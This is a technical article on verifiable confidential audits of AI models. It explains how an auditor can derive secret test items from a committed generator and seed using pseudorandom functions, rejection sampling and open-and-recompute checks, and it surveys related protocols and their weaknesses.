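# Deriving confidential audit items from a committed generator and a secret seed

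## Why the origin of confidential test items needs proof

In a confidential audit of an artificial-intelligence model, the model's owner and the auditor each keep something secret from the other. The owner, usually a company, hides the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. The auditor tests the model on a set of items, each a question with its correct answer, and hides them so that the owner cannot prepare the model for them. The model passes if it answers enough items correctly. Hiding the items makes cheating harder for the owner, but it also prevents everyone except the auditor from judging whether the test was fair.

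One remedy is for the auditor to fix a method for generating items instead of writing a list. The auditor writes a program, the generator, that turns a string of random bits into an item, and draws a short secret random string, the seed, that determines the bits for every item. The auditor publishes sealed versions of both before the test and afterwards proves that the items came from them. The parts of this scheme come from cryptography, election auditing and research on machine-learning audits, though no published protocol seems to combine them all. The case for such a complex scheme depends on what each party can see and has reason to fear.

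### How the audit runs

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and the insurer does not want to show it to anyone. Suppose the bar is 95% accuracy on 1,000 items. The audit then goes like this:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a value that fixes them without showing them.
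2. The auditor sends the 1,000 items.
3. The insurer runs the model on the items and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights answer at least 950 of them correctly.
4. The auditor checks the proof and certifies the committed model.

When the insurer later sends a customer a decision on a claim, it can attach a further proof that the certified model made the decision, so that the insurer cannot secretly use a cheaper or harsher model instead.

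A commitment scheme takes a message and fresh randomness and returns a value to publish. To open that value, the committer discloses the message and the randomness, and anyone can then recompute the value and compare. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same value to two different messages.

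An auditor who wants to commit to a single multiple-choice answer, "C", can use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Publishing the fingerprint of "C" alone would reveal the answer, because the owner could fingerprint all four letters and see which one matches. So the auditor puts a random 32-byte string, called a salt, in front of the letter and publishes the fingerprint of the two together. To learn the answer, the owner would now have to guess the salt. The auditor cannot later claim that the answer was "D", since that would require finding a second salt that gives the same fingerprint. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, commit to every item of a private dataset this way, using 67 bytes per item.

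A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a classroom example, the prover claims that two balls differ in colour, but the verifier is colour-blind and sees them as identical. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A truthful prover is always right, while a bluffing prover can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After enough correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

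Proofs about models have the same structure, but they concern arithmetic instead of balls. In an accuracy proof, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes it, the model's parameters are private, while the test data, the commitment to the parameters and the pass mark are public inputs.

The remaining tool is the pseudorandom function, or PRF. It takes a secret key and an input and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Suppose the auditor feeds the numbers 1 to 8 into a PRF and writes down the last bit of each output. To an outsider the bits look like eight coin tosses, but anyone who holds the key can reproduce them years later. Karamuk and colleagues use HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of adding a key to the hash function above, as the PRF that decides which items of a dataset fall into a sample. A PRF is useful to the auditor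 because a short key can generate as many of these bits as needed, and choosing the key fixes all of them.

### From small proofs to large models

Audits of this kind are recent. In 2020, Zhang, Fang and colleagues published a zero-knowledge accuracy proof for decision trees, which are models built from chains of simple comparisons. In 2021, Liu, Xie and Zhang published accuracy proofs for convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition. Two 2024 papers widened the scope. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues built a system that proves benchmark results for many kinds of model and ties each proof to a hash of the weights. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues had the owner commit to the training data as well as the weights, prove that training on those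 data produced those weights, and then run any audit function a user sends and prove the result. Their method hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

The obstacle was the time needed to generate proofs. For a small language model of about 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove a single inference, and under three seconds to check the proof. At that rate, a test of 1,000 one-word answers would take about 32 days if the proofs ran one after another, though they can run in parallel. Later work addresses far heavier computations. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs of training for large language models.

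### Who sees the items, and when

In all these designs, the owner must run the model on the items to produce the proof, and so receives them in plain form. "Confidential" here means unseen until the model is fixed, an order that Luck and colleagues build into their commit-sample-prove protocol. The items can't be reused to audit the owner's next model, because the owner can train that model on them. Luck and colleagues accept this as a practical limit and name three ways around it: gather fresh data for each audit, audit continuously on users' data, or hide the data during the audit with heavier cryptography.

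That heavier cryptography is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result from private inputs and learn nothing but the result. It is expensive when the parties distrust each other. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training one eight-layer image network under such a protocol could require up to 5 petabytes of traffic, or $450,000 in network charges. Running a test takes much less computation than training, so the estimate is more useful for showing how large the costs can get than for predicting the cost of an audit.

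Trusted hardware is the other route. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its own memory, so the machine's operator cannot read it, and signs a fingerprint of the software it runs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the owner uploads an encrypted model, the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data, and the enclave outputs a single aggregate result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to test a commercial system, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unused prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark.

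The pilot used an enclave to keep the prompts from Google, which owned the model being tested. Users of an enclave must trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude, and here Google was also the cloud provider. Google's own service signed and verified the enclave's report, and some proprietary code was included without full inspection. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and plan to improve on it.

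| Arrangement | Does the owner see the items? | Does the auditor see the weights? | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, once the model is fixed | No | The cryptography, and the order of events |
| Multi-party computation | No | No | The protocol's assumptions about its participants |
| Trusted hardware | No | No | The chip maker, the cloud operator and the software inside |

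The table omits the public because the public sees almost nothing under any of these arrangements. An outsider who wants to check the zero-knowledge proof also needs the items, since they are part of the statement. The parties can replace the items with a commitment to them, but then the outsider learns only that the model reached 95% on some set of 1,000 questions.

### Who suspects whom

The auditor worries that the owner has already trained on the items. Luck and colleagues showed that an owner who knows the audit set in advance can certify a model at over 99% accuracy on it, even though the same model scores under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Most of their experiments used decision trees, and they call their results on neural networks preliminary. The attack works even when the cryptography functions as intended, and six of the nine published audit schemes they examined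 were at least partly vulnerable to it. Several of those schemes don't specify when the owner first sees the test data.

Leakage also happens without any plan to cheat. Xu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), found strong evidence of it in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that across 20 benchmarks some base models (models before any fine-tuning) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving no credit for those items changed the models' ranking. An auditor who uses published questions can no longer assume that any large model is seeing them for the first time.

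The owner has a different concern, that the auditor may have chosen items to make the model fail. Suppose the insurer's model would correctly answer 97% of all the questions that the test claims to cover. It would fail a test of 1,000 such questions drawn at random in about one audit in 4,000. An auditor who picks the questions by hand needs only 51 that the model gets wrong. The auditor can look for them by trying candidates on a similar public model, or can simply leave in ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys. In the zero-knowledge version, the owner at least sees the items and can object that they are odd, but can't show that the auditor went looking for odd ones. When the test runs inside an enclave, the owner sees only a score.

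The public, meaning the insurer's customers, a regulator, or anyone else who relies on the certificate without having taken part, cannot tell an honest audit from a rigged one. The auditor may have handed over the questions early or chosen easy ones. If the model can answer 8,000 questions from a pool of 10,000, the auditor can easily pick 1,000 on which it scores 100%. Karamuk and colleagues note that when a single external auditor draws the sample, outsiders have to trust that auditor "not to collude or err". Keeping the best of many draws is already a known problem in this field. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes a leading laboratory that tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. Selecting questions instead of models would inflate a score just as well and would be harder to spot.

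### What a fixed secret test set leaves open

Auditors usually guard against leakage by writing a test set once and keeping it secret. This protects the auditor only while the set stays secret, and in a zero-knowledge audit each set works only once. It gives the owner no evidence of how the auditor chose the questions, and the public must take the auditor's word both for how they were chosen and for their secrecy.

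South and colleagues concede that a result on an undisclosed benchmark is "information-free in a vacuum", and suggest publishing a hash of a private benchmark together with separate proofs of facts about the dataset. If the auditor publishes a salted hash before having any access to the model, they cannot swap in harder questions after examining it. But the hash doesn't show how the auditor chose the questions, because the auditor can hash a hand-picked list as easily as a random one.

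Full disclosure after the audit does not settle the matter either, because readers still cannot see the 9,000 questions that the auditor left out. They could find ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys among the disclosed ones, but a thousand sound questions can still be a biased selection.

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, gives outsiders evidence about the quality of a private dataset while keeping most of it hidden. The holder first commits to every item and registers the commitment with independent servers. A randomness beacon, a public service that emits fresh random values on a schedule, then determines which items the holder must open for inspection. If a tenth of the items are opened, the chance of catching at least one flawed item is above 99% when fifty are flawed, but only 10% when one is. The guarantee covers only the committed set, and Karamuk and colleagues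 leave it to outside procedures to establish that this set was the right one. An auditor could therefore fill the list with hard but flawless questions and still pass inspection.

The owner and the public have no way to check how the questions were chosen. A program that generates questions from random bits can provide one, because a sceptic can examine the program and the bits can come from a source that nobody controls. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) come close to this in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. In one of their settings, the owner and the verifier run the same deterministic generator on shared random bits from a trusted third party or a public lottery. Couteau et al. assume that the owner has finished training beforehand. This setup prevents anyone from hand-picking questions. But once a lottery result is public, anyone with the program can compute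 the questions, including companies whose models the auditor plans to test later. To keep the questions usable for later audits, the auditor has to keep the random bits secret and still be able to show, if challenged, that they were the right ones.

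## How items are derived from a committed generator and a secret seed

An auditor can avoid the exposure of a public lottery by drawing the seed privately and committing to it in advance. Nobody else can compute the questions before the test, but anyone can compute them after the auditor opens the commitment.

An auditor might want to know whether a lender's model can do loan arithmetic. The generator holds four question templates, numbered 0 to 3, for the total repayment, the total interest, the monthly instalment, and the extra interest from one more year. It fills in a loan between $1,000 and $100,000 in steps of $1,000, a yearly rate between 1% and 8%, and a term between one and eight years. Interest is simple, meaning it is calculated only on the original sum.

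### The protocol

Write G for the generator, s for the seed and n for the number of items.

1. The auditor draws s at random and publishes one commitment to G and another to s, together with n and a name for the audit, the audit identifier.
2. The owner publishes a commitment to the model.
3. For each i from 1 to n, the auditor computes r_i = PRF_s(audit identifier, i), then item i = G(r_i).
4. The auditor sends the items. The owner runs the model on them and proves the score of the committed model.
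5. The auditor opens the commitments to G and s.
6. Anyone who wants to check recomputes the items and compares them with the ones in the audit.

Steps 2 to 4 follow the commit-sample-prove protocol of Luck and colleagues, except that the auditor here runs a PRF instead of drawing a fresh random sample. The rest combines standard parts in a way that no published protocol seems to.

Both parties commit before the owner sees any items, so the owner cannot train on them and the auditor cannot switch to a harsher seed after learning something about the model. An auditor could still try many seeds before step 1 and keep a favourite, but joint or public seeds address this weakness. Committing to G and s separately is more useful than making a single commitment, because the auditor can then open G for inspection while s stays hidden.

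Luck and colleagues prove error bounds for an auditor who samples items independently. The bounds still hold, up to a negligible error, when a PRF replaces the fresh randomness, even though 1,000 items computed from one 256-bit seed are not strictly independent. If some model passed noticeably more often on PRF-derived items than on truly random ones, running it and noting whether it passed would be a way to tell the PRF's outputs from random bits, and a secure PRF rules out any such feasible test. This argument requires that whoever fixed the model did not know s.

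### What goes into the PRF, and how long the seed must be

The auditor has to give the PRF the index i as well as the identifier, because with the identifier alone all 1,000 questions would be identical. Without the identifier, a seed used in March and again in June would produce the same questions both times, and the lender tested in June could get them from the one tested in March. Similarly, the independence guarantee for Karamuk and colleagues' sampling method holds only for distinct inputs.

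Different inputs also have to stay distinct after the program converts them to bytes. If it simply joins the identifier and the index, item 12 of audit "loans-1" and item 2 of audit "loans-11" both become "loans-112" and yield the same question. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by writing every integer at a fixed width and starting with a tag that names the computation's purpose.

The auditor can limit the damage from a leaked seed by adding the owner's model commitment to the PRF input, so that r_i = PRF_s(audit identifier, model commitment, i). An owner who obtains s then cannot train on the coming questions, because any change to the weights changes the commitment and therefore all the questions. The owner could still commit to one finished model many times with different salts and submit the version that draws the easiest test. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes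 a related problem with hardware benchmark records. Including the seed of a record's random check lets anyone repeat the check offline, but it also gives the seed to a producer who wants a false output to pass. The remedy there is to compute the check from a hash of the claimed output.

The seed needs about 256 random bits because an owner who has seen a few items could find a much shorter seed by search. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a program that tries a million per second would test them all in 72 minutes. The loan generator can produce 25,600 different questions, so one known question would leave about 168,000 candidate seeds, a second would leave six or seven, and a third would almost always identify the seed. Finding the seed would not harm an audit that is already over, but it would expose the items in every later audit that uses the same seed. With 256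 bits, the same program would need more than 10^63 years.

A 128-bit seed would already defeat such a search, but a longer one is useful because the secret may have to last a long time. Culnane, Ryan and colleagues (2014) made a similar choice in *vVote*, a design for verifiable electronic voting. They paired 256-bit encryption keys with a hash function in which finding a collision takes only about 2^128 steps. They reasoned that a collision helps a cheat only in the short time when the system generates ballots, while someone who guesses a key can break the secrecy of the vote years later. A long seed gives no protection if its bits are predictable, for example if it is a date or a favourite number written out to 256 bits.

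### From bytes to a question

HMAC-SHA256, the PRF that Karamuk and colleagues use, returns 32 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The loan generator reads them in order and uses each to make a choice. Suppose r_1 begins with the bytes 6, 214, 137, 12 and 203, which are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

| Byte | Choice | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Template | Remainder after dividing by 4 is 2 | Monthly instalment |
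| 214 | Loan | 200 or more, so discard it and read the next byte | None |
| 137 | Loan | Remainder after dividing by 100 is 37, and 0 means $1,000 | $38,000 |
| 12 | Rate | Remainder after dividing by 8 is 4, and 0 means 1% | 5% |
| 203 | Term | Remainder after dividing by 8 is 3, and 0 means one year | 4 years |

The question reads: "A borrower takes out $38,000 at 5% simple interest a year and repays the loan and all the interest in equal monthly instalments over 4 years. How much is each instalment?" The program computes the answer from the same numbers. The interest is $7,600 and the total is $45,600, so each of the 48 instalments is $950.

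The rule that discards 214 keeps the 100 loan sizes equally likely. A common mistake is to divide every byte by 100 and keep the remainder, which favors some sizes because 256 is not a multiple of 100. Remainder 37 comes from three bytes (37, 137 and 237), while remainder 80 comes from only two (80 and 180). Each remainder from 0 to 55 therefore has probability 3/256, and each from 56 to 99 has probability 2/256.

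As a result, about 66% of the questions would concern loans of $56,000 or less, instead of the 56% implied by the stated range. Suppose the model answers 98% of those questions correctly and 90% of the ones about larger loans. Its score over the stated range is 94.48%, below a pass mark of 95%, but its expected score on the skewed test is 95.25%, above the mark. An auditor who wanted to favour a model could introduce such a skew on purpose, since a single remainder operation in a long program looks harmless.

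Rejection sampling fixes the problem. The program discards any byte from 200 to 255 and reads the next one. Two of the 200 remaining values lead to each remainder, so every loan size has probability exactly 1/100. The program reads only about 1.28 bytes per loan on average. The template, rate and term need no rejection because 4 and 8 divide 256 evenly. Karamuk and colleagues apply rejection sampling to 64-bit numbers, where a plain remainder would distort a choice among 100 outcomes by less than one part in 10^17.

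A complicated generator may use more than 32 bytes per item, and the usual remedy is to add a block number to the PRF's input and request another 32. The procedure also needs a rule for repeats, since about 20 pairs will be identical among 1,000 questions drawn from 25,600 possibilities. The auditor can accept the repeats or have the program skip them, but skipping makes question 700 depend on the 699 before it, so nobody can regenerate it on its own. A third option is to number all 25,600 questions and use the seed to drive a partial shuffle that picks 1,000 without repetition, as Karamuk and colleagues do when they sample from a committed list.

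### What the commitment has to cover

Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, a poster from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that public auditability requires both randomness and a precisely specified deterministic process. Couteau and colleagues apply the same principle to their public audit sets, where the parties fix the rule for deriving random bits at the same time as the generator. Anything the auditor leaves out of the commitment can still be changed after the seed is known.

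| Part | In the loan generator | What the auditor could do if the commitment left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that reads the bytes in a set order, including the PRF and its input format | Reinterpret the bytes to get different questions |
| Libraries | The packages for arithmetic and text, with exact versions | Pick whichever version gives the more convenient output |
| Data tables | The lists of loan sizes, rates and terms | Add awkward amounts |
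| Templates | The four question texts | Make the wording vaguer |
| Filters | Any rule that discards a question | Discard the questions that the model would get right |
| Answer rules | The formula, the rounding and the replies that count as correct | Decide late whether "$1,214" is right when the exact instalment is $1,213.89 |
| Number of items | 1,000 | Stop the test at a favourable point |

If a generator uses a solver to filter items, the commitment has to include the solver as well as the code that calls it, because a different version of the solver could let different items through. For example, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of electrical-engineering tasks for AI agents, creates hidden test cases by redrawing the numbers in public ones. It keeps a draw only if a reference solver can solve the new case, the scoring program accepts the solution, and no small change to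 the solution scores higher. Otherwise it redraws by a deterministic rule.

An item's answer can depend on data outside the seed. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents over 100 generators with matching answer checkers, covering algebra, logic, graph theory, games and other domains. The user names a task, a number of items and a seed. The example on its package page generates ten leg-counting questions with seed 42. The third asks how many legs a crab, two lobsters, a human, a cow and a bee have in total, and the answer is 42. That is correct if crabs and lobsters have ten legs each, but a table that left out their claws would give 36.

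Settings matter as much as tables. Users can raise the maximum number of animals or mix several tasks with chosen weights. Stojanovski and colleagues report that moving from easy to hard settings cut the score of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, by 71.9% on code tasks. The library had more than 80 tasks in an older description and more than 100 in a newer one, and according to both, the published package may lag a few days behind the development version. The auditor therefore needs to commit to the exact version, the settings and a copy of the files, not just to "Reasoning Gym with seed 42".

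*Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) translates the templates for 94 tasks so that the same problem appears in 14 languages. An auditor who used this version would also have to commit to the language and the translated text.

The library's seed argument should not replace the PRF. Many ordinary random-number generators are designed for speed and statistical quality, not secrecy. For example, anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from Python's standard generator can compute all the later ones. An auditor can avoid this by computing r_i with the PRF and passing it to the library as the seed for item i alone.

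Whether to publish G at the start or keep it hidden until step 5 is a separate decision. Publishing it lets the owner object to bad templates before the test, but also lets the owner prepare. The lender could train on all 25,600 loan questions. A larger generator doesn't remove the risk. Eisner (2026) concedes that a laboratory that trained on the generator for *EnigmaForge*, a benchmark of generated logic puzzles, could overfit to its style. Reasoning Gym was designed for training, and its documentation lists projects that build on it, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. An auditor who used Reasoning Gym unchanged would partly be measuring whether the owner had practised on it.

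### Getting the same items twice

The check in step 6 works only if a stranger's computer produces exactly the same items as the auditor's. The designers of vVote doubted they could guarantee this, so they left pseudorandom generators out.

The Australian state of Victoria used vVote to collect 1,121 votes in its November 2014 election. Each ballot lists the candidates in random order next to an encrypted copy of the list. Several servers generate the random values for the encryption, publish commitments to them and send the openings privately to the device that makes the ballots. The device is supposed to use only those values. For a random share of the ballots, it later opens the commitments, and anyone can rebuild the encrypted ballots and compare them with the ones the device made. This is the same open-and-recompute check, applied to ballots instead of test questions.

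Culnane and colleagues considered having each server supply one random value per ballot and expanding it with a pseudorandom generator. This would have shrunk a table with one column per candidate, plus one for the serial number, to two columns. They decided against it because different implementations of the generator might produce different sequences, causing a correctly generated ballot to fail the check. They thought the problem could be solved in principle but feared that it would make an independent checking program much harder to write.

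An auditor could copy them by drawing r_1 to r_1,000 separately and committing to each, and the values would take up only 32 kilobytes. But a lone auditor could then hand-pick the questions by choosing each r_i to produce a particular one. This is less of a risk for vVote because its ballot device hashes together values from several servers. A single seed is better for a single auditor, because changing the seed to get rid of one question changes all the others too.

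The scheme therefore needs the PRF, and the auditor has to make sure that implementations agree. This is now manageable for the PRF itself. Karamuk and colleagues specify every input byte by byte and publish test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. A second, independently written implementation of their hashing and selection gave the same outputs as the first on those vectors and on random inputs.

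Getting the generator to produce identical output every time is the harder part. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while JavaScript's usual rounding function gives 3. Calculations with decimal fractions can differ in the last digit between machines, and programs that depend on the clock, the network or the computer's regional settings may produce different output when run again. The loan generator can avoid most of these problems by doing its arithmetic in whole cents and stating its rounding rule. Identical text is much harder to get from generators that use a language model to write the questions.

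Recording the exact software used is a further safeguard. Eisner publishes a command that regenerates any puzzle from its seed, along with SHA-256 hashes of every source file. But a recorded hash is useful only if someone compares it with the files. *GateTruth* (2026), a tool that tests benchmarks for chip-design code, pins its software environment to a digest. Its check detects when copies of that digest differ, but does not verify that the digest matches the contents of the environment.

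### Opening and recomputing

After the audit, the auditor publishes the files that make up G, the seed s and the salts of both commitments. A checker then does the following:

1. Hash the disclosed files and seed with their salts, and compare the results with the commitments from step 1 of the protocol.
2. Confirm that the auditor published those commitments before the owner committed to the model.
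3. Compute r_i and G(r_i) for every i from 1 to n.
4. Compare each result, character by character, with the item in the audit.

If the owner proved its score in zero knowledge on public items, the checker can compare the items directly. If the proof contains only a commitment to the items, the auditor has to open that commitment too. An enclave would have to include a hash of the items in its signed report so that the checker has something to compare.

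The computation is fast for simple generators. Karamuk and colleagues took 239 milliseconds on a laptop to evaluate their PRF for 100,000 items and check the accompanying signature. Because the checker regenerates every item, it detects even a single substitution. If the auditor replaced 51 of the 1,000 loan questions by hand, the checker would find 51 mismatches.

If a library update moves a comma in the text of a question, an honest auditor fails the check just as a dishonest one would. To reduce this risk, someone other than the auditor runs the generator on a throwaway seed before the audit, and the auditor adds the results to the committed files as test vectors. A checker who reruns that seed and gets different results then knows that the fault lies in the software setup and not in the items.

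A match shows where the items came from, but it does not show that their answers are right. In one hidden case from the Power Systems Agent Benchmark, three agents had to locate a fault in an electrical network, and all three correctly named the same section. The scoring program marked them wrong because of an off-by-one error in its model of the fault indicators. The benchmark's tests had missed the error because the reference solver used the same faulty function. If the operators had committed to this generator and recomputed the items, every answer would have matched, including the wrong one. Publishing the code at least gives outsiders a chance to find such errors, and the benchmark checks three of its calculations against answers derived by hand.

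Disclosing s also lets anyone with G compute the items of every audit that uses it, whatever identifiers the auditor chose. The auditor must therefore either draw a new seed for each audit or keep the seed secret and prove in zero knowledge that the items came from it.

### Published systems that come close

A search of work published up to late 2026 found no system that commits in advance to both a generator and a secret seed and uses them to audit a model, though several systems have most of these parts.

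The Power Systems Agent Benchmark comes closest to this design. Its generator is public and its seed is private, so anyone can see how the hidden cases are generated without learning what they are. The operators publish only summary results, because an agent's solution to a hidden case would give away the answer. But the benchmark's description of its hidden cases doesn't mention a commitment to the seed. Without one, an operator who disliked the results of a round could draw a different seed, and outsiders could not tell.

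The design by Couteau and colleagues uses a public random value, so it cannot have a secret seed, and it has not been implemented. Eisner's puzzles and Reasoning Gym's examples have public generators and seeds. GateTruth keeps its test inputs private, but its developers have postponed publishing hash commitments until a later version. Karamuk and colleagues have a working implementation, but it commits to a finished list of items instead of a generator.

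Outside machine learning, vVote works most like this method, since it commits to secret randomness and lets anyone rebuild the ballots. Karamuk and colleagues discuss, as related work, a 2017 law-review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues that combines commitments with fair random choices so that outsiders can oversee automated decisions. The article concerns the decisions themselves, not the questions in a test.

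The technical gap is small. The operators of the Power Systems Agent Benchmark could close much of it by publishing a salted hash of the seed and of the generator's exact version before each round, then revealing both, along with the salt, when the round ends. They would also have to either accept that each round's hidden cases become public or prove where the cases came from without showing the seed.

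## Whether a distribution, rather than a list of items, can be committed

If a lender's model answers 960 of 1,000 loan questions correctly, a regulator cares about the score mainly as evidence of how the model would do on all the questions the auditor could have asked. It therefore matters whether the auditor fixed only the 1,000 questions in advance, or also the probability distribution they came from, meaning the larger pool and the odds of drawing each question. Only some commitments fix the distribution.

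The distribution of a generator G gives the probability of each item when G is run on a uniformly random string of bits r. That probability is the share of all possible strings r that G turns into the item. *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) defines the distribution of a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, in the same way.

The loan generator and its faulty version can print the same 25,600 questions, but their distributions differ. The loan generator uses rejection sampling, which gives each question probability 1/25,600, or 2.56 in 65,536. The faulty version takes remainders without discarding any bytes, which gives a question about a $38,000 loan probability 3 in 65,536 and one about an $81,000 loan probability 2 in 65,536.

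### What each commitment fixes

A simple way to sort commitments is to ask whether anyone could already print the test at the moment the auditor publishes the commitment.

The auditor could commit to a list of items with a Merkle root. To compute it, the auditor hashes each salted item, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any item changes the root. If the list has 1,024 items, the auditor can later prove that one of them belongs to it by disclosing the item, its salt and ten other hashes. The root fixes the list but not how the auditor chose the items, which may all have been picked by hand.

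An auditor who commits to both G and s also commits to a list, because running G on s gives all 1,000 questions. The two commitments are a compressed form of that list, and the compression restricts the auditor. There are about 10^4,408 ordered lists of 1,000 loan questions but only about 10^77 seeds, so nearly all hand-picked lists cannot be produced from any seed. The auditor can still try many seeds and choose the one whose list they prefer.

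An auditor can commit to a distribution by committing to G alone and running it on random bits that nobody knows until later. The committed program sets the probability of every question, but nobody can know which questions will appear until the bits are drawn. The bits might come from a lottery, a randomness beacon or a joint draw by the parties. The auditor can also keep a secret seed, provided that the PRF input also includes a public random value that appears only after the commitments.

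The protocol of Luck and colleagues assumes a distribution D over a pool of questions, but it does not require the auditor to commit to D or to prove that the items came from it. The guarantee that the model stays secret also assumes an auditor who follows the protocol. A commitment to a generator would give the owner a way to hold the auditor to D.

Some distributions have no generator. For example, a hospital considering a diagnostic model wants to know how well it will do on next month's patients, but no program can generate those patients from random bits. The auditor can commit only to the procedure for collecting their cases: which clinics and dates to include, which patients count, who decides the correct diagnosis, and what happens to incomplete records. This stops the auditor from changing the rules after seeing early results, but it does not show that the staff followed them or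 that no cases are missing. Karamuk and colleagues note that in election audits, a separate compliance audit checks completeness.

### How an outsider can check a committed list

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a system for testing language models on private benchmarks, describe a check for the list case. Their "benchmark owner" holds the test items and so corresponds to the auditor. A separate inspector checks the quality of the list:

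1. The auditor commits to each item separately.
2. The inspector picks 100 item numbers at random.
3. The auditor opens those 100 commitments.
4. The inspector examines the items and accepts the list only if all 100 are sound.

If 5% of the items are flawed, the chance that the list passes is about 0.95^100, or 0.006. Without the commitments, the auditor could wait to hear each number and then write a sound question for it.

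A dishonest auditor could still show the inspector a good list and test the model on a poor one. Rajore and colleagues therefore require the auditor to give the model owner the same commitments and to prove in zero knowledge that the test used the committed items. Trusted hardware makes this simpler, because the enclave can take in the commitment and its opening and use only the committed items.

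This check reveals 100 test items to the inspector, which may rule out reusing them. Rajore and colleagues also suggest running the quality check under multi-party computation or in an enclave so that the inspector learns only the result, but this works only if a computer can carry out the check. Karamuk and colleagues add that the inspector supplies the randomness in step 2, so third parties cannot later confirm that the choice was random.

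The test also checks each item separately, so it can reveal a wrong answer key but not bias in a list of individually sound questions. To judge bias, the inspector would need to know what else the auditor might have asked, which a list doesn't show.

### Hard cases

The definition of a committed distribution works well for the loan generator, but real generators are messier, and a dishonest auditor can make one messy on purpose.

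A generator G that stores 1,000 hand-picked questions and uses r to choose one satisfies the definition, because its distribution is uniform over the table. But drawing r later does not protect the owner, because the auditor has already picked every question r could select. If the model gets 80 of the stored questions wrong, it will fail about 8% of a large random sample from the table.

Some generators need tables. For example, a generator of leg-counting puzzles needs a table of animals. What matters is whether a table holds ingredients or finished questions, and someone has to read the program to find out. The program's length is also a clue, because a thousand questions of 200 characters take up about 200 kilobytes before compression, while the loan generator needs only a few kilobytes. An auditor who publishes the length of G with the commitment limits how many finished questions G could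 contain.

Suppose G prints an unanswerable question whenever the first four bytes of r are zero. This happens about once in 4.3 billion draws, so it hardly ever affects a test. A rare branch becomes dangerous if the auditor knows the seed while writing G. The auditor can then compute r_1 to r_1,000, choose 51 of them, store their hashes in G, and have G print a trick question whenever the hash of r matches one.

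An inspector who runs this program on other random strings will see only ordinary loan questions, since the chance that a fresh 256-bit string matches one of the stored hashes is below 10^-75. After the audit, G and s reproduce the test exactly, including the trick questions. Only someone who reads the code would notice the 51 unexplained hashes. Committing to G before s does not prevent this, because outsiders can't see when the auditor drew s. Deriving s from randomness generated after the commitment to G does prevent it, because the auditor cannot know in advance which hashes to store.

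Many generators draw a candidate question, test it, and draw again if it fails. If this filter is part of G, the distribution is still well defined, and the probability of each surviving question is its original probability divided by the share of candidates that pass. But the filter can change the result of the audit. Suppose a model answers 97% of candidates correctly, and the filter discards half of the questions that a similar public model gets right. If the two models make the same mistakes, the first model's error rate rises from 3% to 5.8%, and its expected score falls to 94.2%, below a pass mark of 95%.

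An owner who can read G can at least see this filter and object. If an employee instead deletes awkward questions by hand after the random bits arrive, no distribution was fixed.

A generator that can produce only a million different questions still defines a valid distribution, though 1,000 draws from it have about a 39% chance of including a repeat. The problem, as with the loan questions, is secrecy, because an owner who has the generator can store every question and answer in about 200 megabytes.

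This case also shows that the distinction between lists and distributions does not depend on whether the auditor wrote a program. An auditor could write a million questions, publish a Merkle root over them, and use randomness generated later to pick 1,000. The selected questions would have the same distribution as those from a program that looks up question number k in a table.

Suppose a generator uses r to choose an article from a live online encyclopedia and asks a question about the article's first paragraph. The same r can give different items on different days because the article can change, so the generator has no fixed distribution. Anyone who can edit the article, including the model owner, can also influence the question. As with the hospital's patients, a commitment to this program fixes only a procedure. To fix a distribution, the auditor has to save a copy of the pages and commit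 to it along with the code.

Two programs can have the same distribution but turn the same bytes into different questions. The loan generator reads its bytes in the order template, loan, rate, term. A variant that reads the rate before the loan gives every question the same probability. In the original generator, the bytes 6, 214, 137, 12 and 203 gave a $38,000 loan at 5% over four years, with an instalment of $950. The variant turns them into a $38,000 loan at 7% over five years, with an instalment of $855.

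The four choices can be ordered in 24 ways. An auditor who had committed only to a distribution could wait for the random bits, print all 24 tests and use the most convenient one. The auditor therefore has to commit to one exact program, even though an outsider needs to know only its distribution to judge fairness.

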